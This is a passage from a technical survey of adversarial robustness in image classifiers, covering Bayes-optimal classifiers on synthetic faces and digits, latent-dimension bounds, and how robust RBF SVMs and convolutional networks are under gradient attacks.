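| Vardi and colleagues | m nearly perpendicular examples | ReLU | gradient flow, in the limit | at most order √(d/m), on training examples |
| Frei and colleagues | k nearly perpendicular clusters | ReLU | gradient flow, in the limit | at most order √(d/k), on new inputs |
| Li and colleagues | k perpendicular clusters | ReLU, fixed output weights | gradient descent from small weights, finite time | at most order √(d/k), on new inputs |
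| Min and Vidal | k perpendicular clusters | polynomial ReLU | gradient flow | order √d, on new inputs (rescaled) |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues | one example per class | ReLU | gradient descent, constant step | the optimum, but only in the limit |

The number of examples or clusters, m, explains much of the difference. The robust and fragile radii, √d and √(d/m), differ by a factor of √m, which is large for thousands of examples but only 1.4 for two. With one example per class, a neuron has nothing to average, and maximizing the parameter-space margin gives the best threshold.

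With many clusters, the activation function determines whether averaging reduces the parameter norm. Suppose a class has 50 perpendicular centres of length 1, and the network must give each of them a score of 1. Using a separate neuron for each centre adds 2 per neuron to ‖θ‖², for a total of 100. A single neuron that points towards the centres' average has a cosine of only 1/√50 with each centre, so it needs larger weights and adds 2·50^(p/2). This is 14 for an ordinary ReLU (p = 1), 100 for p = 2 and 707 for p = 3, so averaging gives the smaller norm only when p is below 2.

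The calculation compares only two kinds of network, and gradient flow may not find the one with the smaller norm. But the calculation agrees with Min and Vidal's simulation, and it shows that whether a preference for small weights leads to a robust network can depend on the activation function.

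## Synthetic faces and digits with a known Bayes classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, fitted a probability model to real faces and digits, then drew realistic new images from the model to use as their dataset. Because they knew the distribution of these images, they could calculate the exact Bayes classifier and compare trained classifiers with it. The studies of photographs had to estimate the lowest possible risk without knowing the distribution, and the theorems on trained ReLU networks apply to idealised data such as nearly perpendicular clusters.

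### Drawing images from a known density

The building block is a factor analyser, a Gaussian distribution that varies widely in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. It generates an image as

x = μ + Az + noise,

where μ is a mean image, z contains a few independent standard normal numbers, and the matrix A turns them into a change in the image. The points μ + Az form a flat subspace. The noise has a small standard deviation σ in every pixel and moves the image slightly off the subspace. One flat piece cannot describe all male faces, so Richardson and Weiss used a mixture of factor analysers, whose subspaces together approximate a curved surface.

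They divided CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, by one attribute at a time, such as smiling or not smiling, and fitted a separate mixture to each group. This gave 12 face tasks. Three more tasks used pairs of MNIST digits (0 and 6, 2 and 7, 4 and 5). The face mixtures had one component for every 1,000 photographs, and the digit mixtures had 25 components per class. Each face component had 10 latent numbers in z, and each digit component had 6.

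Both classes are equally common in the new datasets, so the Bayes classifier predicts whichever class has the higher density at an image. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every task. A generative adversarial network would have produced sharper images, but its density is too hard to compute for this purpose.

### When the Bayes classifier is robust

Suppose all components have the same tiny σ. The logarithm of a component's density at x is then approximately

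−(distance from x to the component's subspace)² / (2σ²),

because this term outgrows all the others as σ shrinks. The Bayes classifier therefore predicts the class that has the nearest subspace. An image from class 1 lies almost on its own subspace and at least some distance D from every subspace of class 2. A perturbation of length r changes each of these distances by at most r, so the prediction cannot change while r is below D/2.

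The proof of the main positive theorem uses this idea. As σ tends to zero, the Bayes classifier withstands every perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between subspaces of opposite classes, for almost all images and any number of pixels. The proof also assumes that the components within a class are well separated and that all the matrices A have the same singular values. A simpler theorem covers two round Gaussian clouds, where projecting the data onto the line between the means gives the halfway boundary described earlier. Richardson and Weiss illustrate it with noisy copies of two face images in 49,152 dimensions. An adversary has to alter the face visibly to change the Bayes classifier's prediction, but a convolutional network trained on the same data fails under tiny perturbations.

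The Bayes classifier becomes fragile when the off-subspace variances differ strongly between the classes. Suppose an image lies on a class-1 subspace, 6 away from a class-2 subspace, and the classes have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ in the direction that joins them. The densities are equal roughly where the distances to the two subspaces, each divided by that class's standard deviation, are equal. This puts the boundary a fraction σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂) of the way from the image to the class-2 subspace. An adversary has to move the image by 3 if the standard deviations match, but only by 0.12 if σ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 0.5.

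The negative theorem covers the case where σ₁ tends to zero while class 2 keeps some variance in every direction. The proof uses the direction in which class 1 varies least. Along a line in that direction, the density of class 1 is a narrow spike and the density of class 2 is a broad hump. As σ₁ shrinks, the two points where the curves cross approach the centre of the spike. Nearly all class-1 images lie inside the spike, so almost all of them become arbitrarily close to the boundary. The same holds for mixtures if every component of one class has such a broad counterpart in the other.

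This asymmetry is between the classes, whereas both classes shared the unequal noise in the earlier Gaussian example. It doesn't depend on Gaussian densities. If a feature has the same value in practically every class-1 image, and class 2 gives every combination of feature values a positive probability, then changing that feature by one level is enough to change the Bayes prediction.

Richardson and Weiss emphasise that their theorems do not depend on the number of dimensions, which is true in the limit, but at a fixed σ₁ the dimension matters. If class 2 is broader in thousands of directions, its density is spread more thinly, and the adversary has to move further to reach the boundary.

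### Attacks on the Bayes classifier

To test the theorems, Richardson and Weiss made two versions of each dataset. In the symmetric version, every component has σ = 0.01. In the asymmetric version, each class also has a spherical outlier component with σ = 0.5, centred near the average of all the images. A slight perturbation moves a face far enough off its subspace that the outlier components outweigh the face components in both classes. The prediction then depends on which outlier component's centre is closer to the perturbed image.

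The attack moves an image in small steps along the gradient of the difference in log density until the prediction changes, with no limit on the total distance. The average ℓ2 lengths were:

| Task | Symmetric data | Asymmetric data |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Smiling or not | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

For faces, perturbations that average less than 1.5 are almost invisible and change the vast majority of pixels by no more than 5/255. At around 3, the altered images look clearly different from the originals.

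The attack may have missed shorter perturbations, but the geometry provides an independent check. In the symmetric male/female data, images were on average 6.2 away from the nearest subspace of the other class. Half of this distance is 3.1, close to the measured 3.3.

### Fewer latent dimensions, lower boundary risk

*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) examines how the number of latent dimensions affects the boundary risk of the Bayes classifier. In its basic model, a k-dimensional latent vector z comes from one of two isotropic Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, and the classifier sees the d-dimensional input x = Wz. The paper also covers models that apply an increasing function to each pixel, and models where the label depends on z through a logistic or similar curve.

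For the basic model, their proof shows that an ℓ2 adversary with radius ε causes a boundary risk of at most about

0.4·ε/s,

where s is the smallest factor by which W stretches any latent direction. The Bayes classifier ignores the part of a perturbation that points off the subspace. The part along the subspace shrinks by a factor of at least s when W is undone.

If each of the d pixels has variance 1 and W stretches all latent directions equally, then s = √(d/k). For equally likely classes with a latent mean of length 1, d = 300 and ε = 1, the standard risk is 15.9% for every k, but the boundary risk falls from 34.1% with 300 latent dimensions to 2.5% with three. With fewer latent dimensions, each one has a larger total effect on the pixels, which moves the classes further apart in pixel space. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the bound becomes 0.4·ε√k, which shrinks with fewer latent dimensions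 but doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

Some classifiers are not robust even on low-dimensional data. Javanmard and Mehrabi give the example of a classifier that uses only the sign of the first pixel. At ε = 1, its boundary risk is at least 26% for any k and d. The example is extreme, because this classifier is on average no more accurate than random guessing.

Their theorem on linear classifiers describes a more relevant failure, in which part of the weight vector points off the subspace. This part does not affect predictions on unperturbed data, but the adversary can exploit it. If it is three times as long as the part along the subspace, the classifier keeps its accuracy but tolerates perturbations only 32% as long as it would without that part. Adversarial training of a linear classifier avoids this, and they prove that its boundary risk tends to zero as ε/s does. Ordinary gradient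 descent never removes an off-subspace part that is present in the starting weights, because each update is a combination of training inputs. It can only make that part relatively smaller by growing the part along the subspace.

The MNIST experiments of Javanmard and Mehrabi are weaker evidence. They fitted mixtures with 1, 10 and 100 latent dimensions to the digits 0 and 6 and attacked one image from each model. The Bayes classifier failed at ℓ2 perturbations of 22.6, 11 and 7, respectively. But they computed these perturbations against a separate neural network, then tested them on the Bayes classifier. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an MNIST image typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 9, so a perturbation of 22.6 could replace practically any 6 with a 0. Richardson and Weiss used six latent dimensions and attacked the Bayes classifier directly, and they needed a perturbation of only 3.0 on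 the same pair of digits.

### Classifiers trained on the symmetric data

Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network, a linear SVM and an RBF SVM on images from the symmetric models, where the Bayes classifier is both accurate and robust. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change a correct prediction was:

| Task | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
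| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On all 15 tasks, the network was at least 98% accurate but less robust than the Bayes classifier. It tolerated about a quarter of the optimal perturbation for faces, compared with 60% to 70% for the digits in the table.

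Adding capacity or data did not close the gap. Richardson and Weiss varied the first layer from 4 to 32 filters, increased the depth to about 20 layers and trained on up to a million images, but found no significant improvement. Fawzi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on real CIFAR-10 images. Going from one hidden layer to two increased robustness, but adding a third helped little and adding filters had almost no effect.

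The linear SVM was 100% accurate on every task and still the most fragile classifier. Its training favors a large margin, but its boundary must be a hyperplane, while the Bayes boundary is curved. Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues on real digits support this explanation. For 4 against 5, with images scaled to length 1, half the distance between the class means was 0.14, which is the largest average perturbation that a perfectly accurate linear classifier can tolerate. Their linear SVM tolerated 0.08 on average, so better training could not have made it much more robust.

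Adversarial training with TRADES made the network more robust. But only one of the settings Richardson and Weiss tried gave a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than the Bayes classifier and the RBF SVM.

### How robust was the RBF SVM?

The RBF SVM, which Richardson and Weiss describe as both accurate and robust, averaged 95% accuracy on the 12 face tasks, with a low of 86% for brown hair. The other classifiers were at or near 100%. The SVM's reported percentages on these tasks are all even numbers, which suggests that each comes from only 50 test images, but the 12 tasks together would make 600 images, enough to show that the loss of accuracy is real.

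The average perturbation covers only successful attacks on images that the classifier originally got right. Some attacks on the RBF SVM failed. On the smiling task, its accuracy was 96% before the attack and 10% after. The 10% seems to include the 4% of images that the SVM originally got wrong and the attack made it classify correctly, because the two accuracies always add up to 100% for the network and the linear SVM. If so, the attack failed on 6% of the images for smiling and on between 2% and 22% across the face tasks.

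These failures cannot explain the SVM's advantage over the network. Even if all the missing images for the smiling task lay on the boundary, the SVM's average would fall only from 2.23 to about 2.09, still above the network's 0.86. For eyeglasses, which tied for the highest failure rate, it would fall from 2.39 to 1.86, still above the network's 0.98.

A more serious problem is that the successful attacks may have changed the inputs more than necessary. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) showed that the gradient can be a poor guide for attacking an RBF SVM with a large γ. The score is almost flat far from the training points, so the attack stalls there, and elsewhere the gradient can point away from the boundary.

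For example, suppose an RBF SVM is trained on two points of the number line, one class at 0 and the other at 2. The boundary is at 1 for every γ, so an input at −0.1 is always 1.1 away from it. With γ = 0.1, a gradient attack on this input moves right, towards the boundary. With γ = 1, the point at 2 has so little influence that the gradient leads left, away from 0, and the attack never succeeds. The direction changes at γ ≈ 0.69. A search along the straight line from the input to the training point at 2 would find the boundary immediately.

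Han and Rubinstein found a similarly sharp threshold in experiments on two sets of digits and a set of emails, where a small decrease in γ made many more attacks succeed. They propose choosing γ above this threshold as a defence. This defends against this attack, but a different one might still find a short perturbation.

Richardson and Weiss chose the highest γ that still gave high accuracy, which is where this problem is most likely. They repeated some experiments with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches harder for a short perturbation, and found perturbations of similar length. But that attack also relies on gradients, so it may fail in the same way. The margin bound for RBF kernels would have given a guaranteed lower limit on the perturbation length, but they report only the results of attacks.

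Independent measurements of RBF SVMs are mixed. Fawzi and colleagues attacked SVMs trained on 1,000 to 2,000 real images scaled to length 1. They compared the average perturbation with the average distance to the nearest image of the other class:

| Task | Linear SVM | Best RBF SVM | Distance to the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

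They consider the RBF SVM robust on the digits but not on CIFAR-10. Richardson and Weiss found that RBF SVMs were the most robust trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 pairs too, but the disagreement is partly due to scale. An unscaled CIFAR-10 image has a length of roughly 30, so a perturbation of 0.06 corresponds to about 1.8. The results conflict more clearly on the size of the RBF SVM's advantage. Here it tolerated perturbations 1.5 times as large as the linear SVM did, compared with about four to six times as large on the synthetic face tasks in the earlier table.

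The average perturbation needed to change a classifier's output can also hide a difference in robustness between the classes. Fawzi and colleagues note that an RBF SVM often assigns "small pockets" around the training points to one class and the rest of the space to the other. Images in the pockets may then be easy to attack even if the average is large.

The synthetic experiments measure all distances in the ℓ2 norm, which gives little information about robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 distance of 2.83, the RBF SVM's average for the digits 4 and 5, guarantees an ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.10 in 784 dimensions, whereas a common ℓ∞ radius for MNIST is 0.3.

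In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) address several of these doubts by testing SVMs and other kernel classifiers on five image datasets, including CIFAR-10, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They compared these classifiers with neural networks ranging from fully connected ones to WideResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network. Kernel classifiers were consistently more robust than networks with standard training. Their accuracy under attack was up to 40 percentage points higher with many classes and up to 70 points higher with two, while standard accuracy was nearly equal. On some datasets, kernel classifiers without adversarial training were about as robust as adversarially trained networks.

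Their main attack, AutoPGD, follows gradients with an adaptive step size. They also used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed inputs. This helps when the computed gradient is misleading, but not when the score really is flat around the input or slopes the wrong way. Yadav and colleagues also cite a study by Wang that found linear and Gaussian-kernel SVMs not to be robust, and they attribute robustness to kernels "with proper tuning". The evidence for an advantage over ordinary networks is therefore fairly good, but the size of that advantage depends on the kernel, the tuning and the attack.

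### Is training at fault?

Richardson and Weiss conclude that suboptimal learning, not the data, makes the network fragile on the symmetric data. Much of this conclusion holds even if the RBF SVM is less robust than it looks, because successful attacks prove that the network is fragile and the geometry of the subspaces shows that the Bayes classifier is robust. So a classifier exists that is at least as accurate as the network and far more robust.

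The SVM also bears on whether a learner can find such a classifier from a finite sample. If its measured robustness is roughly right, a shortage of data does not explain the network's failure, since both learned from the same images. The tests with up to a million images also suggest this. But the SVM gave up some accuracy, so it did not match the Bayes classifier in accuracy or robustness.

The experiments do not separate the effects of the training method from those of the architecture. The Bayes classifier for a face task compares an image with about 200 subspaces, and a small convolutional network may be unable to represent such a boundary. Adversarial training made the network robust but less accurate, which would also fit a lack of capacity. The tests of width and depth are evidence against this explanation, but they covered only fairly small networks. The theorems on two-layer ReLU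 networks show that training can lead to a fragile solution even when the architecture allows a robust one, though they apply to much simpler data.

Useful non-robust features may explain the apparent conflict between Richardson and Weiss, whose networks were fragile even though the data had no asymmetries, and Ilyas and colleagues, who made standard training more robust by removing non-robust features from the images. Data without asymmetries can still contain such features. The linear SVM's score is one, since it predicted every label correctly but small perturbations reversed it. The network may have relied on similar features. If so, the symmetric data are an example of the case that Ilyas and colleagues describe, in which standard training finds a fragile classifier although a robust and accurate one exists.

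By contrast, standard training reached the Bayes classifier with the linear transformers Kumano studied, but that classifier was vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

### From synthetic images to photographs

The synthetic images are realistic but somewhat blurred. Networks trained on them were on average 5 to 6 percentage points less accurate on real CelebA photographs than networks trained on those photographs. The synthetic images therefore resemble real faces enough for the classifiers to work on both, but that resemblance does not show that real faces have the matching off-subspace variances that make the Bayes classifier robust. Richardson and Weiss imposed those variances on the model and accept that real data may contain asymmetries.

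They repeated the comparison on five real CelebA tasks and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Again, the RBF SVM was the most robust and the linear SVM the least. On CelebA, the RBF SVM's accuracy averaged 89.9%, against 92.5% for the network. On CIFAR-10, it was about 7% less accurate than the network, and the linear SVM was another 25% less accurate. They had made only a minimal search for good SVM settings. Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier for these images, the SVM may have traded accuracy for robustness.

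A generative model can also be used to bound the robustness of every classifier at once. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) did this for CIFAR-10. It predicts that, for 25% of images, a perturbation of at most a tenth of the image's norm will change the prediction of any classifier. An adversarially trained network tolerated perturbations only about a tenth as large. But no known classifier reaches the bound, so the gap may come from a loose bound as well as from poor training. On the symmetric faces, by contrast, the benchmark is an actual classifier.

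*SynBench* (2022) evaluates the representations of pretrained networks without choosing a particular task. Its reference is a set of Gaussian classes, for which the robust Bayes classifier has a known formula.

Researchers have since applied adversarial training to much larger models and datasets. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-101 convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. Its accuracy is 71.0% on unaltered images and 46.5% and 42.2% under two attacks. Without a known Bayes classifier, we cannot tell how much of this loss was avoidable. Nobody seems to have repeated the synthetic-face experiment with transformers or large modern convolutional networks, so its results for networks apply only to the small models of around 2020.
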